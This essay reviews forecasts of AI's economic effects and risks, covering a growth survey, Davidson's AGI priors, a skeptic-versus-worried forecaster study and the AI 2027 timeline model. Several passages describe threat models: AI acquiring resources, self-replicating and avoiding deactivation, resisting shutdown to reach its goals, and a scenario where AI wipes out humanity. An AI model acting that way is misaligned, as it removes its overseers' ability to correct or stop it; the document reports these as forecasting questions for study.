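*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago ran between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who spent eight hours on it on average. They predicted American economic growth both overall and if AI progressed rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can finish years of research in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

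| Median forecast of yearly growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are a little higher than most official and private ones, which put growth at around 2% for the rest of the decade. Growth of about 4% in the rapid scenario would be a large change, but the American economy grew by an average of 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. Small differences in growth also compound, so under the economists' forecasts the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast.

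On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, including 14% for the rapid scenario. They still expected modest growth because earlier technologies had spread slowly, and because of an aging population, trade conflicts and shortages of energy and chips. In effect, most of them were comparing AI with electricity and the personal computer rather than with the start of farming. They were much less sure about growth in the rapid scenario, where the median economist's range for the late 2040s was 1% to 7%. A few experts expected growth well above 10%.

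Karger and colleagues also examined why the experts disagreed. They found that disagreement in the long-run forecasts came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy. An earlier analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham had instead attributed most of the disagreement to different expectations about AI's abilities.

For example, suppose two experts agree that the rapid scenario would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts will differ by only 0.3 points. If instead they both give it a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 10%, their forecasts will differ by about one point.

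The survey closed before AI solved the famous mathematics problems of autumn 2026, so the 14% chance given to the rapid scenario may already be out of date. But if we treat the medians as averages, an economist who raised that chance to 50% would raise their growth forecast for the late 2040s by only about 0.4 percentage points. For most of these economists, then, news of a more capable model is weak evidence about growth. They would learn more from seeing what happens to output in an industry where AI can already do most of the work.

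Most of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted did not complete the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference.

### A prior for AGI from decades of failure

The same problem of choosing a history arises in forecasting when AGI will arrive. In a second report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe if they knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

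He started with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only the number of times it has risen before. The rule gives a 20% chance of building AGI between 2021 and 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

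Davidson therefore made the first year's chance, p, something the forecaster has to choose. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1 / (300 + 64), or 1 in 364. Each further failure lowers it slightly. The chance of at least one success in the next k years works out as

k / (1/p + n + k − 1)

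which for 16 years gives 16 / (300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or about 4%.

The 64 failures reduced the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. In this model, the long record of failure is therefore weak evidence for anyone who thought from the start that building human-level machines would probably take centuries. This weakens the common argument that nobody should expect such machines soon because AI researchers have been promising them for decades. The result depends much more on p. The chance by 2036 is 1.5% if p is 1/1000 and 8.9% if p is 1/100.

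To choose p, Davidson compared AGI with several classes of past cases. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years, and made a rough correction for having picked only successes. He counted two occasions on which a technology had transformed work and society. He also used figures on well-known mathematical conjectures, each of which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

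The answer also depends on what counts as one attempt. Davidson tried replacing the calendar year with a 1% increase in all the work AI researchers had ever done, or with a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest model. Both had been growing quickly, so there would be many more attempts before 2036. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036 under each definition. The low, central and high columns correspond to yearly chances of 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100.

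| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains the method, called the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. Davidson agreed that treating research as a series of separate attempts was unrealistic. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these models gave yearly chances within a factor of two of his simpler model's. But this does not help choose p, which has the largest effect.

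Davidson's method deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to its goal, and that omission now matters a great deal. By the end of 2026 there have been six more years without AGI. For someone who still uses p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 has therefore fallen from 4% to 10 / (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%. Yet in those same years language models went from toys to solving Millennium Prize problems.

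The 2.6% should be only a starting point, because Bayes' rule lets people add the missing evidence. If the progress of those six years was ten times as likely in a world that will have AGI by 2036 as in one that will not, the chance rises to about 21%. If it was 37 times as likely, the chance is 50%. Even a ratio of ten changes the estimate more than choosing p = 1/100 instead of p = 1/1000. People can disagree about the right ratio, as Ruthenis and his readers did over the mathematics, and in 2026 that disagreement matters more than which class of old technologies they started from.

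### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

Hanson argued about these methods in November 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepted that people should predict some things from past cases, notably their own projects. He also thought that detailed calculation works for machines whose parts engineers understand precisely, such as the first moon rocket. He trusted neither method for things whose causes differ from those of anything before. He thought people could still reason about the causes of such things, but could reach only loose conclusions without numbers.

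Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the long-running trend of rapid improvement in computer chips. Human engineers produced that trend, and he saw no reason for it to continue at the old rate if minds that ran a million times faster took over the work. He was confident that progress would be faster, but would not say by how much.

Hanson replied that he preferred concepts economists had already used to explain many different events, whereas Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few others had adopted or tested. Hanson was not very sure of his own extrapolation. He put the chance that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before at 25% to 50%. They disagreed most about whether a single AI, written by hand, would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and Yudkowsky seemed to put it above 10%.

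Later events have not settled that question, but they show how hard it was to reason about causes in advance. The discussion covered two approaches to machine intelligence, programming it by hand and copying human brains into computers. Hanson guessed that copied brains would come first. Today's language models use neither approach, since they learn their abilities from data.

In a later essay, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the outside view to end arguments. One commenter had dismissed self-improving AI by classing it with religious prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. Hanson compared it with farming and industry, and Yudkowsky could compare it with the origin of life. He called this "reference class tennis", and noted that whatever happened, someone could say afterward that it had resembled their favorite class all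 along.

He contrasted this with research on students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they had in the past. A forecaster who knows this can safely ignore a student's explanation of why this time will be different, because there are many past cases and the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. The start of farming does not resemble self-improving AI that closely.

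Hanson replied in the comments that Yudkowsky was being unfair, because Hanson had kept discussing the subject long after publishing his extrapolation. He thought that inside and outside views differed only in degree, and that the useful question was how reliable each side's concepts had proved when other people used them. He has a point, but a good record in economics does not show that a concept will work for a technology that changes who or what does the work.

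### The reference class problem

Philosophers had been discussing the underlying difficulty, known as the reference class problem, for much longer. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of fifty-year-olds, the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners, and the death rate differs in each. We cannot tell from these statistics which rate is this person's chance of dying. Counting only people in all three classes would leave very few cases to estimate a rate from.

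Alan Hájek, a philosopher who reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that the problem affects both the view of probability as a frequency and most other accounts of probability that offer real guidance on what to believe. His partial solution was to treat every probability as conditional, so a person has one chance of dying given that they smoke and another given that they run, but no unconditional chance. On this view, the 2% forecast and the forecast of a jump do not contradict each other, because the first is conditional on the growth of rich countries since about 1870 and the second on the growth of the world since 10,000 BCE. Hájek acknowledged that a person making a decision still has to choose which condition to rely on.

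In 2021, Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view", partly in response to this kind of dispute. *Taboo "Outside View"* begins with someone's claim that any attempt to understand AGI takeoff must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view would be far more useful if there had been many such events. He suggested the word "analogy" for comparisons with only a few, loosely similar cases. Hanson's growth modes would be an analogy by this standard. Kokotajlo also listed things people called outside views and things they called inside views, and Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model was on both lists.

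A critical reviewer of the essay replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism" without anyone giving them up. The reviewer had found the outside view very helpful in practice, and had found that telling people to avoid the term tended to make conversations worse. The reviewer thought it would be enough for people to say more exactly what they meant. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal very sensible but still preferred his own, because others had told him that avoiding the term helped. Even a reader who kept using the term agreed that applying it to Hanson's model overstated how strong the reasoning was.

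### Testing a reference class

It helps to choose a reference class, and write down why it fits, before working out what it predicts. Otherwise, people can always find one that supports what they already expect, whether they think AI will change little or a lot. Davidson acknowledges that he sometimes adjusted his inputs when the results looked unreasonable. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it means that his 8% partly reflects what he already found plausible, so it is less independent as evidence than it appears.

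The forecaster should next work out the forecast from the reference class that an informed opponent would choose. If both classes give similar answers, the choice matters little. If they don't, the forecaster can test each on older data, as Hanson and Roodman did, and then decide how much weight to give it. Averaging the answers and planning for the result would be a mistake. Someone who gives an 80% chance to 2% growth and a 20% chance to 30% growth would get an average of 7.6%, which neither history supports. They would do better to plan for 2% while keeping some protection against 30%.

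The most important consideration is whether the same cause produced the past cases and will still operate in the new one. For example, the mathematical conjectures that Davidson used had a yearly chance of 1 in 170 of being resolved when humans did the work. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve one problem on a list of a hundred about every 20 months. In 2026, when AI began to do the work, dozens of open problems were resolved within a few months.

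Applied to economic growth, the test raises the same question that divided the experts in the survey. Over the last 150 years, growth held steady at about 2% a year in economies where people did most of the work and research, and where greater wealth did not produce more people. Before that, growth accelerated over a long period because greater output led to a larger population and more ideas, which raised output further. The longer history is the better guide to AI only if an economy can use its extra output to build more AI and machines that do nearly everything workers and researchers do. If people remain necessary for even a modest share of the work, that share will limit growth, and the last 150 years are the better guide.

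## Eight weeks of argument between skeptical and worried forecasters

People who forecast the dangers of AI also disagree about which history to start from. Some start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and others from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people from the two camps to argue for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that neither side had moved far toward the other. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a shorter version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

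The format was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. In the institute's 2022 tournament, all 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well, and the institute expected their forecasts to be above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

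They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried experts | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

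Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried experts lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began. Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another only corrected a typing error. One skeptic doubled a forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

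### Whether they had understood each other

Some readers of the 2022 tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore gave them time to do so. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried expert. The skeptics also had extra reading and could question specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

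At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on both sides. The worried experts gave the same arguments for skepticism as the skeptics did: extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The skeptics could explain why the worried experts expected fast progress and thought alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) would be hard.

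Simple misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points, though some participants still complained that the other side had misread them. A person can summarize an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer than eight weeks.

### How to score a crux

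The groups may have disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things in the next few years. To find out, the participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their view of the larger question. They and the organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The organizers turned the most promising into precise questions, nearly all about events by 2030, and asked everyone how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened.

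In one of the study's examples, a person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of some event at 20%. If the event happens, the 25% will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the 25% will rise to 29.7%. These numbers have to fit together:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The rule behind this is conservation of expected evidence. A person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If they think the answer will probably make them slightly more confident, they must also see a small chance that it will make them much less confident. Someone who is sure that next year's AI models will make them expect AGI sooner should already expect it sooner.

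One skeptic discovered this during the project. He had started at 0.000001%, then said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his forecast, almost certainly upward. He realized that his forecast might therefore be too low and multiplied it by ten. The rule also limits how likely a skeptic can think a large upward revision is. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance that it will be 1% or higher in 2030, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%.

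To compare cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much each answer would change a person's forecast, then weighted the changes by how likely the answers were:

value of information = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast if no, forecast now)

D measures the distance between a new forecast q and an old forecast p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

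D is zero when the forecast stays the same. Because D uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as substantial, which matters when half of the participants have forecasts near zero. With logarithms to base 10, the example scores about 0.013. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would score 0.244, so this crux provides about 5% of the value of knowing the outcome. For about half of the worried experts, the best question on the list provided at least 5%. The median skeptic's best question provided nearly 10%, but the skeptic had much less uncertainty to resolve.

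Dramatic events can make poor cruxes because they are unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, but gave those disasters only a 0.25% chance of happening. Several popular topics, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, scored zero for the median person in both groups.

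### The best crux and its position in 2026

The most useful question for bringing the groups together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively, and avoid deactivation when running outside a controlled environment. The median worried expert gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. For about 40% of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a worried expert, some version of this question would reduce their disagreement more than any other question.

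The reduction is still small. Rosenberg and colleagues work through a typical pair, with the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Chance of catastrophe now | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Chance of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (skeptic) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 15% |
| Yael (worried) | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 31.5% |

A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19. If the chance of yes is 22%, a compromise between the two forecasters' estimates, the expected gap is about one point smaller than it is now, or about 5% smaller on the study's logarithmic scale. At Yael's own estimate of 31.5%, the expected gap does not shrink at all, because Yael's expected forecast after the answer must equal Yael's current one (conservation of expected evidence) and Blake's hardly changes. Nearly all of the convergence would come from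 worried people becoming less worried if several more years passed without these abilities appearing.

As of December 2026, the question has four years left. OpenAI's newest models succeeded on AISI's simulated network, which is relevant to the second ability because a model that can break into computers can use them. But this does not show that a model could copy itself onto other machines or resist a shutdown. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic concerned the speed of research. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the condition about deactivation is ambiguous. Leading models need specialized hardware, and on one reading the task would take a team of human engineers.

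Someone might reasonably think the network result is three times as likely if the answer will be yes as if it will be no. That would raise the median worried expert's forecast from 25% to 50%, but the median skeptic's from 1% to only 3%. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence, and the gap between them would have grown from 24 percentage points to 47.

Another question on the list asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a Millennium Prize problem or one of a few comparable ones. The answer is in effect already yes. The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the worried experts 10%. In 2023 the median skeptic expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The worried experts' medians were 20% and about 24%, so they expected to be slightly less worried after such a breakthrough. By both groups' own forecasts,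 the mathematics of 2026 should have done almost nothing to settle their argument.

Participants may have been wrong about how they would react. They spent only ten minutes on most of these questions, including the one about mathematics. When they spent an hour on the question about escalating disasters, the worried group's median forecast if the disasters happened fell from 37% to 17%. Most worried participants had also said that new AI policies would change their forecasts little, but some lowered them during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

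### Theory, demonstrations and trust

The groups disagreed more deeply about what counts as good evidence. The skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, such as the argument that an AI with almost any goal would seek resources and resist being switched off because both would help it reach that goal. They accepted that this could happen, but wanted to see a real system do it before they called it likely. They pointed out that theories about complex events usually go wrong somewhere, and that each uncertain step in an argument makes the whole less probable.

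The worried experts were more willing to rely on such reasoning. They thought that past cases were a poor guide to something as new as AI more capable than people. Some of them also reversed the argument about chains, saying that if humanity's survival also requires many things to go right, then survival is the improbable outcome. The arithmetic is the same for either outcome, so the conclusion depends on which one a person treats as the default, and multiplying probabilities cannot settle that.

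Both groups also paid most attention to people like themselves. For skeptics, the most informative question about 2030 was whether superforecasters would come to see at least a 5% risk of extinction. For the worried group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median worried forecast would fall to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants were mostly treating a change of mind as a sign that new facts had emerged, which is reasonable. But it means that only one group would change its forecast in response to the same news. Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress, but the skeptics' question was about extinction risk.

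### Near agreement over a thousand years

The gap shrank when participants considered a longer period and a wider range of harm. Besides extinction, they forecast whether AI would halve the human population or leave the typical person rating their life below four out of ten.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Worried experts | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
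| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The figures are medians, so they need not add up to 100%. They imply that the worried experts saw about a 40% chance of serious harm within a thousand years, and the skeptics about 30%. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected people to remain necessary for some important tasks and robots to improve more slowly than software.

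Some of the agreement comes from asking about milder outcomes. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought AI roughly five times as likely to cause something extremely bad as to cause extinction, and found the focus on extinction misleading. But the choice of outcome explains only part of the gap between the two groups. When the institute asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, the median was 32% among the worried forecasters and 1% among the skeptics. The remaining disagreement is largely about timing, which matters a great deal to anyone planning the next thirty years. It also cannot be tested soon, because a forecaster who expects the trouble after 2200 would not be surprised if this century passed without it.

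### What disagreement should do to a belief

Philosophers have asked what people should do when an epistemic peer, someone just as well informed and just as good at reasoning, reaches a different conclusion. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends at a restaurant each work out everyone's share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally reliable in the past, and neither has had more wine or less sleep. Christensen concludes that both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

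The same year, Adam Elga defended a similar position, now known as the equal weight view. Before comparing answers, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be right. Discovering a disagreement gives neither of them a reason to change that estimate in their own favor. If I could treat the mere fact that you disagree with me as evidence that you are less reliable, I could become more confident in my own judgment without ever checking an answer.

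Equal weight would have required both groups in the study to move a long way, but exactly where they should have met depends on how their forecasts are averaged. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Averaging the odds geometrically, as Rosenberg and colleagues did when they combined a pair's forecasts of a crux, gives about 1.7%. The participants did not come close to either figure.

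Elga's view might excuse both groups for not revising their forecasts more. He thought that people on opposite sides of a dispute such as abortion usually disagree about so many related questions that they never considered each other equally reliable on the subject. The same was true here, because each side distrusted the other's way of reasoning. Christensen is stricter and holds that people must judge an opponent's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute, so a skeptic could not consider the worried experts less reliable for trusting long theoretical arguments. The skeptic could point to superforecasters' records on short-term questions, and the worried experts to their knowledge of AI, but neither qualification shows much about how well someone can forecast 2100. By Christensen's standard, both groups probably should have revised their forecasts more than they did.

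Thomas Kelly has argued for giving more weight to the original evidence. Suppose two people study the same facts, and one judges correctly what they support while the other makes a mistake. Kelly denies that they must revise their beliefs equally when they find that they disagree, since the first person has a better reason for their belief. In a 2005 paper he gave the disagreement very little weight. He later accepted that a peer's opinion is evidence too, but held that it should add to the original evidence, not replace it. Otherwise, two people who had both reasoned badly could become reasonable just by averaging their opinions.

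On Kelly's view, at least one group may have been right to hold firm. The skeptics were right to stay near zero if long theoretical arguments about new technologies are as unreliable as they believed, and the worried experts were right to stay near 20% if the arguments about AI's goals are sound. But each group thought it was the one that had read the evidence correctly, and Kelly's view gives neither a way to check.

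The two groups started from different priors, one based on slow change and the other on species that displaced their rivals. Their standoff is therefore consistent with a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. As *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* puts it, rational people who start with identical priors, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and final probabilities, must end up with the same probabilities. Identical priors are rare in practice. Participants also learned few new facts about AI from eight weeks of discussion, so even perfect reasoners might have remained far apart.

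### What an outsider can infer

The failure to converge is weak evidence about which group is right, because both would probably have kept their views either way. It is better evidence about whether one side has an argument strong enough to win over any careful person who studies it. Suppose an outsider gives a 50% chance that such an argument exists, and thinks the groups would have a 30% chance of failing to converge if it does and a 90% chance if it doesn't. The outsider should then lower the 50% to 25%. Anyone who finds one side's case overwhelming after an evening's reading has reason for caution, because most of the people who spent 80 hours on it, with its defenders available to answer questions, did not.

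The organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap does not show how divided experts are. The 11 forecasts in each group are also not independent, because participants closely followed the views of people like themselves. Similar stubbornness occurs outside AI. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

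Most of the study's questions will resolve in 2030, and one group may prove to have predicted them better. It is unclear how much that should count in judging the groups' forecasts for 2100. Tetlock and colleagues found in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that experts could beat simple base rates on some questions even 25 years ahead, but were much less accurate than over two years. No comparable evidence exists for forecasts 75 years ahead.

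An outsider who cannot judge the arguments can still average the skeptics' 0.12% and the worried experts' 20%, weighting each forecast by how much they trust the group behind it. Someone who thinks the two groups equally likely to have the right approach should put the risk at about 10%. Someone 90% confident in the skeptics should put it at 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%, and even 99% confidence gives 0.3%, more than twice the skeptics' figure. To share the skeptics' forecast, an outsider has to be almost certain that the worried experts are wrong. But anybody could sway this average by announcing a large enough number, so the outsider first needs some reason to take a group seriously, such as relevant knowledge or a record of good forecasts. Both groups in this study met that requirement.

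## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Most of the questions that divided the skeptics and the worried experts will stay open until 2030. Two other accounts of AI's future, published in April 2025, made claims that readers could start checking within months. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors, is a story in which AI goes from a programmer's assistant to superintelligence in about three years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its effects to spread over decades. Both teams had seen much the same benchmark scores and products.

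### From automated coding to superintelligence

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains its models above all to help with AI research. In 2025 and 2026 its agents improve gradually. By March 2027 they can do all the programming. They then take over the rest of the research, such as deciding which experiments to run, and each generation builds a better one. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, summarizes what follows in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI passes the human level in mid-2027, becomes superintelligent by early 2028 and has automated most of the economy by about 2029. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries neglect safety as they race each other. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

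In the AI 2027 scenario, AI research speeds up well before AI can do all of it. A model called Agent-2 triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. The model is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist at judging which ones are worth running.

The later steps are harder to support with evidence than the first. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that programming is only one part of AI research and takes up a shrinking share of researchers' time. He adds that a company that replaced its whole staff with AI might still lack the computing power to run many more experiments. Its research might go only twice as fast, or it might go 10 or 20 times as fast, and he thinks nobody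 knows which.

AI 2027 sets its story in 2027 because Kokotajlo considered that the most likely year for the acceleration. His median, the year by which he gave it a 50% chance of happening, had moved to 2028 by publication. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower.

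A forecast's mode can come years before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 8% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 44% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the event has only a 28% chance of happening by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative chance first passes 50%.

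### Methods, applications and adoption

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor separate AI methods, applications and adoption, much as Sarma and colleagues do. Narayanan's slide presentation, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the three with programming. The large language model is a new method, and a code editor built around it is an application. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and goes further when people change their habits to suit the technology, for instance by having software made just for them. A company can release a better model every few months, but in fields where mistakes are dangerous, adoption may come decades after the method because institutions and regulators move slowly.

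In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who was then at Open Philanthropy, discuss why OpenAI's Deep Research was more useful than an agent that shops online. Narayanan explains that a bad paragraph in a report does its reader little harm, while a shopping agent's mistake costs money. Developers can make the agent more reliable by training it on its mistakes, but many of these happen only when people use it for real purchases, and few people want to be the first to try it.

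Progress could slow as an agent becomes more reliable, because its developers have fewer mistakes to learn from. If an agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 purchases, they need about 100,000 purchases to collect 100 mistakes. Once it makes only one in 10,000, they need about a million. If they need a similar number of mistakes at each stage, every tenfold gain in reliability takes ten times as much use as the last.

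A technology can be "normal" in this sense and still be important. Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI could eventually automate most cognitive work, as machines now do most physical work, and that people would still control it and decide what to use it for. *AI as Normal Technology* also recommends treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argues that doing so will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

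*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. In the conversation, Cotra objected that regulated fields such as medicine and law will determine when AI has replaced the last job, but explosive change could begin in another field. She worried that companies would use AI mostly for their own research, so that outsiders would notice little until very late. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expects that AI will have to learn much of what it needs from real use. He also thought the companies had already put far more effort into products than they had wanted to.

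### How the timeline model worked

*AI 2027* came with a computer model that forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that could do the programming in AI research 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as people. The simpler of the model's two versions started from METR's measurements of time horizons. In early 2025 the best AI system's horizon at 80% reliability was about 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated it was doubling every 4.5 months.

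They then had to decide how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic, who made the forecast with Lifland, chose a month and a half. Lifland chose ten years, because METR's tasks were easier than much of the work at an AI company. Each put about 40% on the doubling time staying constant and about 40% on every doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. In the second case, n doublings take

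months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The table gives the results, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 months |

The model then added some months for the AI to become cheap and subtracted others because better AI would speed up research. It repeated the calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to produce a range of dates.

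### A physicist's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and found serious problems, described in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The most striking is in the bottom row of the table. When each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity on the same date wherever it starts. If AI's horizon in 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the formula would still take it to a month and a half of work in under 45 months. This 60-billion-fold reduction in the starting point delays the result by little more than a year. Roodman's model of economic growth has the same property.

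The date therefore depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters hardly explained this figure and did not vary it in their simulations. At 5%, Lifland's ten-year horizon would be 51 months away instead of 37. At 15%, it would be 28 months away.

Titotal also ran the model backward and found that it implied AI research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. With the model's speedups included, even its "exponential" curve grew faster than an exponential, and its main curves fitted METR's measurements poorly.

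Two other curves, each with three parameters, fitted the measurements well. The difference in fit was negligible, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. METR had only 11 data points, too few to choose between them. By choosing different curves and finding reasons to ignore some of the data, titotal could get superhuman coders within a year, in ten years or never.

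The forecasters preferred their more complicated version, which started from a date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates they had chosen themselves. Titotal also found that a graph the team had shared widely as the forecast of *AI 2027* did not come from either version.

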